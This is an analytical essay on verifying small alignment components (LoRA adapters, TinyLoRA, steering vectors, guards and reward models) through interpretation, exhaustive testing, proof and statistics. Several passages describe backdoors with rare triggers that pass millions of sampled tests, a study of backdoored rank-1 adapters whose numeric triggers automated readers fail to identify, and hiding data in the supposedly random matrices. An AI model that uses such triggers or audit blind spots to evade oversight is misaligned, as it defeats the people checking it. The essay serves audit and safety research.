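# Can small alignment adapters be verified in ways full models cannot?

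## Small alignment components and four ways to verify them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on a very large body of text. They then train it further to behave as they and its users intend, for instance to help with a tax return but refuse to help with a nerve agent. Researchers call this effort alignment.

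Developers can align a model by adjusting all of its weights, or they can leave the large model, called the base model, unchanged and do much of the alignment with a small component attached to it or placed beside it. Four kinds of small alignment component are in common use: LoRA adapters, steering vectors, guard classifiers and reward models. Nobody can inspect tens of billions of weights one by one, but people might be able to understand a component with a few thousand numbers, test it completely or prove things about it.

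A component's position in the base model matters as much as its size. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. The vectors produced along the way are the model's activations, and the running total at each text position is the residual stream. Most of the arithmetic inside a layer is multiplying vectors by large weight matrices.

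### Inside the computation: LoRA adapters and steering vectors

A LoRA adapter is a correction to one or more of those matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method (the name stands for low-rank adaptation) because retraining all 175 billion weights of GPT-3 for every new task was too expensive. They freeze a weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it:

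$$W' = W + BA$$

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank. The layer now computes Wx + BAx for an input x. Hu and colleagues start B at zero so that training begins from the unchanged base model. They also multiply the update by a constant that one can fold into B.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. A rank-1 adapter for it has 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 numbers, and a rank-16 adapter has 131,072, which is still under 1% of the matrix. Rank-16 adapters on two such matrices in each of 32 layers add up to about 8.4 million numbers, so an adapter that is small relative to the base model isn't always small enough to read. Researchers have also trained adapters far smaller than a single rank-1 update.

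Rank 1 deserves a closer look, because there the mechanism is completely visible. B is then a single column b and A a single row a, and the update becomes

$$BAx = b\,(a \cdot x)$$

The part in brackets is a scalar that measures how far the input points along the direction a. The adapter multiplies the fixed vector b by this scalar and adds the result to the layer's output. Take a = (1, 0, −1) and b = (0, 3, 0). The input (2, 5, 1) gives the scalar 1, so the adapter adds (0, 3, 0). The input (1, 5, 1) gives 0, so the adapter adds nothing. In the usual shorthand, a rank-1 update reads one direction and writes one direction. Higher-rank updates use several such pairs at once. *BaLoRA* (2026) calls A the "reduction" matrix and B the "reconstruction" matrix.

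A developer might train an alignment adapter on a few thousand harmful requests paired with polite refusals. The developer can ship the adapter as a separate file, or compute W + BA once and store only the sum. Merging does not slow the model down, and anyone who has the adapter can undo the merge by subtracting BA. But someone who receives only the merged weights, without the original model to compare them with, has no small component to inspect.

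Adapters can work well at very low ranks. Hu and colleagues adapted two attention matrices per layer of GPT-3 to turn questions into database queries, and got 73.4% accuracy at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 91.3% at rank 1 and 91.4% at rank 64. Hu and colleagues did not expect low ranks to work for every task, for example when adapting a model to a different language from the one it was pre-trained on.

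"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" also examines why such a small update is enough. In one layer of GPT-3, the original matrix acted along the four directions of a trained rank-4 update with a strength of 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the matrix's own strongest directions. The update itself had a strength of 6.91, about 21.5 times the 0.32. The paper's interpretation is that the adapter amplifies features that the base model had learned but not emphasised. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a simple adapter. But if the adapter mostly amplifies existing features, nobody can tell from its numbers alone what those features are, because the meaning of the directions a and b lies in the base model.

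A low rank in each matrix also does not guarantee a small change to the model as a whole. Zeng and Lee (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* that in a purely linear network of L layers, adapters of rank R in every layer can together produce a change of rank R times L, because the ranks add up across layers. For ordinary fully connected networks, they proved that adapters can turn a frozen network into any smaller target network, provided the rank is at least the frozen network's width times the ratio of the target's depth to its own. For example, a frozen network 32 layers deep and 4,096 wide needs rank 128 to become any chosen one-layer network of the same width. For transformers, their threshold is half the embedding size (the length of the vector for each token), which would be 2,048 in a model of width 4,096. These results show only that such adapters exist, under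 mild assumptions. Training may never find them, and the ranks in everyday use for transformers are far below 2,048. Still, the results show that a low parameter count is not enough to conclude that an adapter is harmless.

A steering vector is simpler still. It changes the model's activations at run time and leaves the weights alone. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method, which is to choose a concept, compute a vector for its direction in activation space, and add that vector to the activations at chosen layers during generation. A common way to compute the vector is to run the model on contrasting prompts, such as a truthful and a deceptive one, and subtract one set of activations from the other. A developer who wants more candid answers could multiply the resulting vector by some strength and add it at every text position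 in layer 15. In a model of width 4,096, the whole component is 4,096 numbers, a layer and a strength.

A steering vector is closely related to a rank-1 adapter on a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, since both add a multiple of one fixed vector. The steering vector is added at the same strength whatever the text is about, while the adapter computes its strength from its input.

### Beside the model: guard classifiers and reward models

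A guard classifier labels prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the synthesis route of a nerve agent. The guard labels the prompt as harmful, and the surrounding software returns a refusal without calling the base model. A second check can run on the base model's answer before the user sees it. Some guards use only the text and others use the base model's activations, but both kinds output a label that ordinary software then acts on.

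A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one score. Given a question about resetting a router, it might score a clear set of steps at 2.1 and a rude reply at −0.4. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Ostermann and colleagues summarise it, developers first train the reward model on people's preferences between answers and then train the language model to earn high scores. Developers usually leave the reward model out of the finished product, so its faults reach users indirectly, through what the language model learned from the faulty scores.

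Many guards and reward models are whole transformers with billions of parameters. The small part is either the head, which turns the last activation vector into a score, or an adapter that specialises the transformer for the job. At width 4,096, a linear head with one output has 4,096 weights and one constant. A person can check everything about that formula and still know very little about the scores, because the transformer computes its input.

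### Four meanings of "verify"

People who call a component verified may have any of four rather different things in mind.

People who say they have verified a small alignment component may mean that they can explain its mechanism. For a rank-1 adapter, they would need to explain which texts make the scalar large, what the written direction b does in later layers, and why the two together produce refusals. A good explanation makes predictions that experiments can contradict. For example, if this one is right, deleting b should remove the refusals and leave other behavior unchanged. Small size helps a great deal because there are few directions to explain, but an explanation that fits every example checked can still miss a rare case.

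Exhaustive testing means running every input in a finite set. If all of them pass, the set contains no failures. But the number of possible texts grows quickly with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a fixed question has 100,000 possible one-token answers, ten billion two-token answers and 10<sup>15</sup> three-token answers. A machine checking a thousand answers a second would need under two minutes for the one-token answers, about four months for the two-token answers and more than 30,000 years for the three-token answers.

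A component's own range of behaviour can be much smaller than this. If the software stores the scalar of a rank-1 adapter as a 16-bit number, that scalar has at most 65,536 possible values, so one could list every vector the adapter can add. This would completely test the adapter in isolation, but not the model, because the same added vector can have different effects in different texts.

Formal proof goes further because it can cover infinitely many inputs. It needs a specification, which is an exact statement of what the component must do, and it yields a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that the stated property holds for every point in a stated set. For example, it can be proved that a rank-1 adapter leaves the layer's output unchanged whenever a · x = 0, and that for every input x, the length of the vector it adds is at most the product of the lengths of a, b and x. Neither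 property describes the model's refusals, which are what the developer cares about.

Statistical testing is what most evaluations of language models amount to. The tester draws prompts at random, runs them and counts failures. Suppose the system fails on a fraction p of the prompts in some distribution. The chance that n independent random prompts all pass is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A tester who has seen n clean results can rule out, at 95% confidence, only those values of p for which this chance is below 5%:

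$$(1-p)^n < 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. So 3,000 clean tests rule out failure rates above about one in a thousand. A service that handles a million prompts a day from the same distribution could still fail nearly a thousand times a day. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million clean tests.

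This formula has no term for the size of the component. A rank-1 adapter and a fully retrained model need the same number of tests for the same bound, so any verification advantage of small components has to come from one of the other three methods. The bound also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger is a string that no ordinary prompt contains, a model can fail every time it occurs and still pass three million tests drawn from ordinary prompts.

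### A critical part small enough to analyse

The idea of making the critical part small and checking it completely comes from computer security. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, but feared that a legitimate user might write a program to take over the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's work on the problem. The usual practice was to have a "tiger team" attack the system and then fix the flaws it found. Anderson doubted the value of this, because a failed attack doesn't show that a system is secure, and no known tiger team had yet failed to break in anyway. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) describes the backdoor problem in nearly its present form, as a "trap door" in the software that a unique string of input characters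 activates.

The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. Anderson required that it be tamper-proof, that it always be in use, even for privileged software, and that it be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". In the second volume, Anderson equated this third requirement with being capable of proof. Anderson considered systems of more than 100,000 instructions virtually impossible to validate, so GCOS III, an operating system of the day with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software, failed on size alone.

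*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) was the first to carry out this programme for a general-purpose operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full privileges. It proved that the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C always follow an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, and a computer program checked the proof. The work took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on the proof specific to seL4 and the rest on tools, languages and libraries. Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects before the proof of the C code began in earnest. The verification then found another 144 that testing had missed.

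After finishing the first stage of that project's proof, the team added a feature that changed less than 5% of the code. Re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year, 17% of the original proof effort, because the new feature broke assumptions that other parts of the kernel relied on. A small change to a system, such as an adapter, takes little work to verify only if its effects stay local.

The seL4 result depends on a clear specification and a known interface to everything outside the proof. Klein and colleagues concede that their proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains to be trusted, including about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, roughly 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the hardware. Some devices can write directly to memory and could overwrite the kernel, so the guarantee applies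 to a machine with such devices only if their drivers are also proved correct. The list is short enough for an engineer to go through item by item.

Of the two conditions, specification now looks like the harder one to meet, even for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's language model Claude has proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years, so size is less of an obstacle than it was in 1972 or 2009. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification and to the choice of models and assumptions. They write for a company that sells formal verification, but their point is sound, and it applies more strongly to alignment. A reference monitor can use a table of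 users and files in which each entry determines whether a request is allowed. Nobody has such a table for harmful requests. For an adapter or a guard, one can usually specify only a substitute exactly, such as a limit on how far a score can move, and must then argue that the substitute is related to harm.

The four kinds of component have very different interfaces. A guard classifier resembles a reference monitor because it takes a prompt and returns a label, and the surrounding software can ensure that every request passes through it. But a guard that is a transformer with billions of parameters is far too large for the complete analysis Anderson had in mind. A reward model also has a narrow output, a single score, but that score affects the finished model's behaviour only through a whole training run. LoRA adapters and steering vectors are small enough to analyse, but their output enters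 the residual stream, where every later layer can use it, and those layers belong to a base model that has no specification. Ostermann and colleagues note that composing several LoRA adapters cleanly remains challenging, so separate checks of two adapters may not hold for the pair. Anderson's requirement that the component be tamperproof also fails wherever users hold the weights, since they can remove an adapter or train over it.

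Anyone who claims to have verified a small alignment component therefore has to say what people can verify about the component, and whether the result also holds for the whole system, including abilities of the base model that did not come up in the component's training.

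## An adapter with thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, present TinyLoRA, a method that can shrink an adapter to a single trained number. Their main example has 13 numbers and takes up 26 bytes. They report that it raises the score of a language model with 7.6 billion weights from 76% to 91% on a test of school mathematics. If small size alone made an adapter verifiable, this one would be easy to verify.

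### From a weight matrix to thirteen numbers

Even a rank-1 adapter for a large model holds thousands of numbers. TinyLoRA takes its vectors from the frozen matrix and trains only the parameters that combine them.

The first step is a singular value decomposition, a standard way of rewriting a matrix W as a list of components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called the singular value. TinyLoRA keeps only the r strongest components. Morris and colleagues use r = 2 in their main experiments because a larger r made the results worse. The matrix U holds the two output directions, V holds the two input directions and Σ holds the two singular values.

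An earlier method, LoRA-XS, puts a small trainable r × r matrix R between these frozen parts, so that the update is UΣRV<sup>⊤</sup>. With r = 2, that leaves four numbers to train per weight matrix. TinyLoRA goes further and builds R out of random matrices P<sub>i</sub>, which it draws once and never trains:

$$R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \cdots + v_uP_u$$

Training changes only the short vector v = (v<sub>1</sub>, …, v<sub>u</sub>). With u = 1, v is a single number that scales a fixed random change, so doubling v doubles the change. Suppose the two singular values are 20 and 10, P has rows (1, −2) and (0.5, 1), and v is 0.01. An input that has component 1 along each input direction gives P(1, 1) = (−1, 1.5). Multiplying by v and by the singular values gives (−0.2, 0.15), so the layer's output changes by −0.2 along the first output direction and 0.15 along the second.

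The last step is to share numbers between matrices. Qwen2.5-7B, the model in the main example, has 28 layers according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), and TinyLoRA adapts seven matrices in each, so one number per matrix would give 196 parameters. Morris and colleagues also tested that size. If neighbouring matrices share a number in groups of 16, there are 13 groups, the last one smaller, which fits the count in the paper's title.

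Those 26 bytes are a compressed form of a much larger change. Each of the 196 matrices receives its own rank-2 update, and writing all the updates out as an ordinary LoRA adapter would take about 5 million numbers. To reconstruct the updates from the 26 bytes, an auditor needs the base model, the random matrices and the exact decompositions. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) re-tested the method on ten models in *How Low Can You Go*. They had to store the decompositions with each adapter so that others could rebuild it exactly on different hardware.

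There is also little to interpret in the trained numbers. In a rank-1 adapter, training picks the directions, and one can try to work out what they mean, but here the directions come from W and a random matrix mixes them.

### How much the thirteen numbers improved

GSM8K is a set of math word problems, 7,500 of them for training. Morris and colleagues trained on these in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model writes four solutions to each problem, a program checks whether each final answer exactly matches the correct one, and training makes the solutions that score above the group's average more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce written solutions token by token.

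Reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, from 76% to 91% with 13 trainable parameters and to 95% with 120. Training a single parameter added about 4 points. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. The paper's explanation is that supervised training has to fit every detail of a written solution, including many that have nothing to do with getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning, the reward for four solutions carries at most four bits, all of them about correctness.

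A second experiment used 8,523 harder problems from the MATH collection for training and averaged the scores on six tests, including GSM8K. The average rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained parameters and to 53.2 with 196, compared with 55.2 when all the weights were trained. But before this training, the model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, compared with 76% in the first experiment.

The paper explains only part of this discrepancy. Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully trained scores in the second experiment from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). *SimpleRL-Zoo* lists those scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with pre-training only, but Morris and colleagues label them Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Qwen Team reports a GSM8K score of 91.6% for the untrained Instruct model, and Kulkarni and colleagues measured that model on all six tests.

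| Model | GSM8K | Average of six tests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no further training | 88.2 | 40.3 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Plain, all weights trained | 91.7 | 55.2 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Instruct (as labelled), 13 numbers trained | 91.8 | 50.1 | Morris and colleagues |
| Instruct, no further training, most likely token each time | 91.7 | 51.4 | Kulkarni and colleagues |
| Instruct, no further training, tokens sampled at random | 90.9 | 48.4 | Kulkarni and colleagues |

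If the label is right, the 13 numbers may have added almost nothing in the second experiment, but if the trained model was really the plain one, the gain of 9.8 points is a fair comparison. The published figures aren't enough to tell which model was trained. The paper also doesn't explain why the Instruct model started at 76% in the first experiment. The exact-match check may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, in which case part of the rise to 91% came from learning the expected format.

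The re-test suggests that the effect is real but depends heavily on the model. Reinforcement learning with 16 trained parameters changed the Instruct model's scores on sampled answers by only 0.1 points on both GSM8K and MATH-500, a 500-problem test. On plain Qwen2.5-7B, the same number of parameters added 12.7 and 14.3 points. When the plain model always chose its most likely next token, the gains shrank to 0.5 and 3.7 points, because it already scored 88.0% and 64.0% without the adapter. Much of the adapter's effect was therefore to make the model's random samples more like its best guesses. Kulkarni and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens, about a third of the limit in the original MATH runs, which may have hidden gains from longer reasoning.

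Very small adapters worked less well on models from other families. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they mention evidence that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Kulkarni and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train up to four parameters on Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and gained at most 1.9 points.

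Within the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance. Morris and colleagues expect that models with trillions of weights may need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks. This trend should concern auditors, because the adapter shrinks as the model it steers grows.

### Trying every setting

Thirteen 16-bit numbers have 2<sup>208</sup> possible settings, about 4 × 10<sup>62</sup>. A machine that tried a billion a second would need about 10<sup>46</sup> years to try them all. A one-number adapter has only 65,536 settings, so testing every one on 1,000 prompts is feasible and takes about 66 million answers. A typical reinforcement learning run in the re-test generated about 101,000 answers, so the full test would take as many answers as about 650 such runs. The study comprised 2,098 training runs.

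But this would exhaust the settings and only sample the prompts. Suppose there are N settings, and the auditor wants to be 95% sure that none of those with a failure rate above p slips through n random prompts without a failure. The chance that at least one does is at most N(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the auditor needs about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(20N)}{p}$$

For p = 0.001, testing one setting takes about 3,000 prompts. Testing 65,536 settings takes about 14,100, and the same prompts can be used for every setting. Even 2<sup>208</sup> settings would need only about 147,000 prompts, if it were possible to test them all, because the number of prompts grows with the logarithm of N, the number of settings. As with any sampling, a backdoor stays hidden at every setting if its trigger is absent from the prompts.

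Searching the settings takes less computation than listing them all. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model of accuracy as a function of the adapter's numbers and uses it to choose the next setting to try. This matched or beat reinforcement learning with up to four numbers, but did worse with 64 or 256. An auditor could use the same method to look for the setting that produces the most harmful answers. The search might well find a bad setting, but failing to find one would be weak evidence that none exists, because a model that always picks its most likely token can change its answer abruptly between two neighbouring settings.

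### A guarantee from a short description

The same logarithm gives small adapters one real statistical advantage. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a lower limit on an adapter's accuracy on new prompts from the same distribution as its training prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, that accuracy is no lower than the accuracy on the training prompts minus

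$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where C is the adapter's length in bits, m the number of training prompts and n the number of answers sampled for each. For 208 bits, 7,500 prompts, 64 answers each and δ = 0.05, the formula subtracts 11.6 percentage points. An ordinary rank-1 adapter on all 196 matrices takes about 40 million bits, and the formula would subtract some 4,900 points, which guarantees nothing.

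Zhu and colleagues first trained a larger adapter for a 4-billion-parameter model, then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate it and rounded each of its numbers to one of five values. The guaranteed accuracy on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's.

This guarantee concerns average accuracy, so it allows rare failures of any severity. It also assumes that nobody used the training problems to make the base model, which is doubtful for Qwen and GSM8K. An auditor who has fresh prompts with known answers doesn't need the guarantee, because Zhu and colleagues show that the term for the adapter's length disappears when the test prompts played no part in choosing the adapter. A short description saves the work of collecting a separate test set.

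### Why a small update need not have a small effect

An auditor might try instead to prove that such a small update cannot change the model much. At a single matrix this is easy. If ΔW is the update and σ<sub>max</sub> stands for a matrix's largest singular value, then for every input x

$$\|\Delta W x\| \le \sigma_{\max}(\Delta W)\,\|x\|$$

For TinyLoRA, σ<sub>max</sub>(ΔW) is at most σ<sub>max</sub>(W) times σ<sub>max</sub>(R). In the worked example above, this bound is 20 × 0.0235 = 0.47, so the change in the output is never longer than 0.47 times the input. Anyone can quickly compute this bound for all 196 matrices.

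The worst-case bound starts to loosen in the next layer. Each layer adds the update it computes to its input. If the update never changes by more than the input does, this addition can at most double the difference between two inputs. With this illustrative factor of 2, the bound grows by a factor of 2<sup>28</sup>, about 2.7 × 10<sup>8</sup>, over 28 layers. A difference of 0.001 at the start could then be as large as 268,000 at the end, which is too loose a limit to rule anything out.

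The real effect is normally far smaller than the bound, because the bound assumes that every layer amplifies the difference as much as it can. Proving a tighter bound requires analysing what the later layers actually do, and those layers belong to the base model, so verifying a 26-byte adapter means analysing 7.6 billion weights.

Even a tight limit on the final vectors would not determine the text. If the two most likely next tokens score 5.00 and 4.99, a change of just over 0.01 can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may differ too.

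### What 208 bits can carry

There are two ways to read the TinyLoRA result, and both seem right to me as far as they go.

The first helps the auditor. Before training starts, the base model and the random matrices limit the result to 2<sup>208</sup> possible models, and training picks one of them. That choice carries as much information as 26 characters of text, so the adapter can't have memorised a long recipe or a large set of facts that the base model lacked. This argument holds only if the random matrices are truly random. With r = 2 they hold at least four numbers for each of the 196 matrices, or at least 784 in all, and a dishonest developer who chose those numbers deliberately could use them to store much more than 26 bytes.

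The second reading is less comforting, because a short description limits what training added but can select behaviour as complex as anything the base model can compute. The instruction "Answer every time in Latin" is also 26 characters long, and it can change nearly every word a model writes. The instruction contains no Latin grammar, because the model supplies that.

Morris and colleagues lean towards this view, suggesting that the model already has the knowledge needed for the problems and that only its style has to change, for instance towards longer answers. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) had similarly proposed that reinforcement learning with ordinary LoRA adapters quickly teaches the format of reasoning and leaves the underlying knowledge mostly alone. Both are hypotheses, but Kulkarni and colleagues found a concrete case. With two trained numbers, a small Qwen mathematics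 model gained 27.3 points on GSM8K, partly because the adapter stopped it from repeating text in a loop.

Training all the weights may do more than this. When Zeng and colleagues trained a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model in full, it stayed at least 13 points ahead of the untrained version even when both had up to 128 attempts at each problem. This lead is hard to explain as only a change in which answers come out first.

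All these TinyLoRA experiments reward answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics, and none is about safety. Morris and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing. Others have trained very small adapters for safety, but harmfulness can't be checked against a list of correct answers. Even if a 26-byte adapter could make a model refuse dangerous requests, the base model would still have to recognise them, and an auditor who checked every bit of the adapter would not have examined that ability.

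## Reading a rank-1 adapter and a trained steering vector

Training sets the directions of ordinary rank-1 adapters and trained steering vectors, unlike those of the thirteen-parameter adapters, so they may mean something. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) labelled every direction that a rank-1 adapter reads. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) traced single steering vectors through the last layers of two models. Both groups trained for reasoning, mostly on mathematics, and neither studied safety.

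### One scalar per matrix

Ward and colleagues added a rank-1 adapter to Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Each of the model's 64 layers has an attention part, which moves information between text positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The adapter covers the four attention matrices and three MLP matrices in every layer, 448 in all. It has roughly eight million numbers, under 0.03% of the model's size.

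An observer can follow what the adapter is doing without reading all eight million parameters. Since b is fixed, the scalar a · x determines what the adapter adds at each matrix, so 448 scalars per token describe its whole contribution. The observer can record these scalars while the model works through a problem and see which ones become large at which words.

Ward and colleagues trained the adapter on 1,000 problems with long worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. For comparison, they also trained all of the base model's weights.

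| Test | Before training | Rank-1 adapter | All weights trained | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

Some of these shares rest on few questions. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 73% means the adapter solved 8 more problems than the base model, and full training solved 11 more. On GPQA Diamond, the adapter gained 18 problems and full training gained 20. Still, the adapter clearly produces most of the gain from full training, so it is worth explaining.

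To label a scalar, Ward and colleagues found the 64 passages in the training data where it was largest and gave them to the language model GPT-5 mini. They asked the model to describe the common pattern in at most ten words, then judge whether the pattern was specific and fitted every example. One scalar was large at the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they start to reconsider a step. Another was large at single-letter variables and exponents, and a third at the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules.

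Only 22% of the 448 directions got the top grade, "cleanly monosemantic", which means they had one clear meaning. The rate was about the same for neurons in the base model's MLPs, of which there are more than a million. The adapter therefore has far fewer parts to interpret than the base model, but the individual parts are no easier to interpret.

A direction can be hard to label because it takes part in several patterns at once. A sparse autoencoder, a standard tool for separating such patterns, is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ward and colleagues trained one on the 448 scalars, with an average of 16 active features per token. About 2,000 features remained after they removed those that never became active. GPT-5 mini judged 62% of them cleanly monosemantic and another 22% broad but consistent. Examples include "Hmm" as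 a sign of hesitation, "is" used as an equals sign in definitions, and parts of the formula for the volume of a sphere.

The autoencoder's features are clearer than the directions, but there are more of them to read. About 1,240 of 2,000 features were clean, compared with about 100 of 448 directions. The autoencoder's reconstruction is also approximate, and the labels don't cover whatever it leaves out.

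The grades are limited evidence that the labels are accurate. GPT-5 mini graded each label on the same 64 passages it had used to write the label, so a good grade does not show that the label predicts what happens in new text. The passages also came from the training data, so they can't show how a scalar behaves when someone asks for medical advice or a poem. Ward and colleagues suspect that automatic labels often miss a feature's true role.

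Some evidence supports concentrating on the largest values. *How Many Ranks Does a Token Need?* (2026) reports that a token's responses to the rank-1 parts of a trained LoRA adapter consist of a few large values above random noise, and that the noise is about as wide as in an untrained adapter. Dropping the small responses left an average of 8.6 of the 32 parts per token and improved accuracy by 2.2 to 3.2 points. If Ward's adapter behaves the same way, most of its small scalars can be ignored, though a rare text could still make one of them large.

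### From labels to effects

The labels describe when the adapter acts. Ward and colleagues say less about how the vector b that it writes affects the answer.

They first switched off parts of the adapter and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 mattered most, and the MLP adapters mattered more than the attention adapters. They then removed each type of adapter completely. Without the attention adapters, the model kept 87% of its gain on MATH-500, 50% on AIME and 28% on GPQA. Without the MLP adapters, it kept 13% of the gain on MATH-500 and 17% on GPQA, and its AIME score fell to 13.3%, below the score before training.

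If the two groups worked independently, the shares of the gain that each keeps alone should add up to about 100%, as they do on MATH-500. On GPQA they add up to only 45%, so more than half of that gain needs both groups together. Even good labels for the separate directions would not explain this part.

Ward and colleagues also tried to show that individual directions cause particular behaviour by adding them to the model as steering vectors, but the results were inconclusive. They saw little effect until the strength was more than 50 times the normal activation, when the model became prone to backtracking and writing "Wait". Almost any vector of that size might disturb a model, so the backtracking is weak evidence of what the direction does at its usual strength. Their work shows when many of the scalars are large and that the adapters matter in combination, but it doesn't connect a particular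 label to a particular effect.

### Automated readers for adapter directions

A newer method generates texts that activate a direction instead of searching for existing ones. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction as input and produce text that strongly activates it in the original model. The training reward was the cosine similarity between the direction and the original model's activations on the text (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles). Anyone can check a result by running the text through the original model, whereas a verbal description can't be checked this way. The check shows that the text activates the direction, but very different texts may activate it too.

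De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the reader on 48 rank-1 adapters with known backdoors. The trigger was a word such as "Norway" in 32 of them and a three-digit code in the other 16. When the trigger appeared, the adapter made the model produce a short list of related words, such as "rage, hate, destroy". For the word-triggered adapters, 85% of the texts written from the output direction contained one of that adapter's hidden words, while at most 2% contained one of a different adapter's hidden words.

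The input direction was harder to read. The texts named the trigger word 69% of the time and the numeric code 0% of the time, although the code-triggered adapters worked on 95% of new prompts containing their code. An adapter can evidently respond reliably to a trigger that a reader can't identify from its input direction. The 69% also overstates what an auditor could achieve, because it uses whichever sign of the direction gave the better result. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to consider both signs, and pooling them lowers the figure to 35%.

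The difference between reading and writing has a plausible explanation. The output direction has to make the model produce certain words, so it probably lies close to the model's usual representation of them. The input direction only has to separate the trigger from the other training texts, and many directions might do that. If this is right, it's a problem for audits, because the auditor needs to know the trigger to test for the backdoor.

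The same reader did well on steering vectors, which have no input direction. Given eight of the reader's texts, a language model picked the right concept out of ten candidates for 95.8% of 334 vectors. When given passages found by searching ten million tokens of web text instead, it picked the right concept for 61.4%.

### A blind spot in existing autoencoders

Researchers have published sparse autoencoders for several open models, so an auditor might use one of those to inspect an adapter. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, found that this works badly. The study trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on Gemma-2-9B and recorded the residual stream with and without the adapter. It then passed the difference h through Gemma Scope, a published set of autoencoders for the base model, and measured the relative error of the reconstruction ĥ:

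$$\varepsilon = \frac{\|h-\hat h\|}{\|h\|}$$

Gemma Scope's error was between 1.13 and 2.46 in all 24 combinations of rank and layer, which is worse than the error of 1 that an autoencoder would get by always returning zero. Prasanth K trained new autoencoders on the differences, and their error on new text was 0.34 to 0.65, which is 46% to 86% lower than Gemma Scope's.

The warning is reasonable, but the experiment exaggerates the problem. The Gemma Scope autoencoders were trained to reconstruct whole activation vectors, but the experiment ran them on differences between two activations. A fairer test would check whether their error rises on the adapted model's full activations. The adapters also had so little effect that the adapted model gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, which Prasanth K calls the study's main limitation.

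Prasanth K also argues that the adapter's features point in new directions, because their cosine similarity to their closest matches in Gemma Scope averaged only 0.071. The paper compares this with the expected similarity between random vectors, which is about zero. But each feature's figure is the best of 16,384 matches, and the best match among that many random directions in 3,584 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.067. The adapter's features were therefore about as close to Gemma Scope's as random directions would be. They may be truly new, or many of them may have barely moved from their random starting values.

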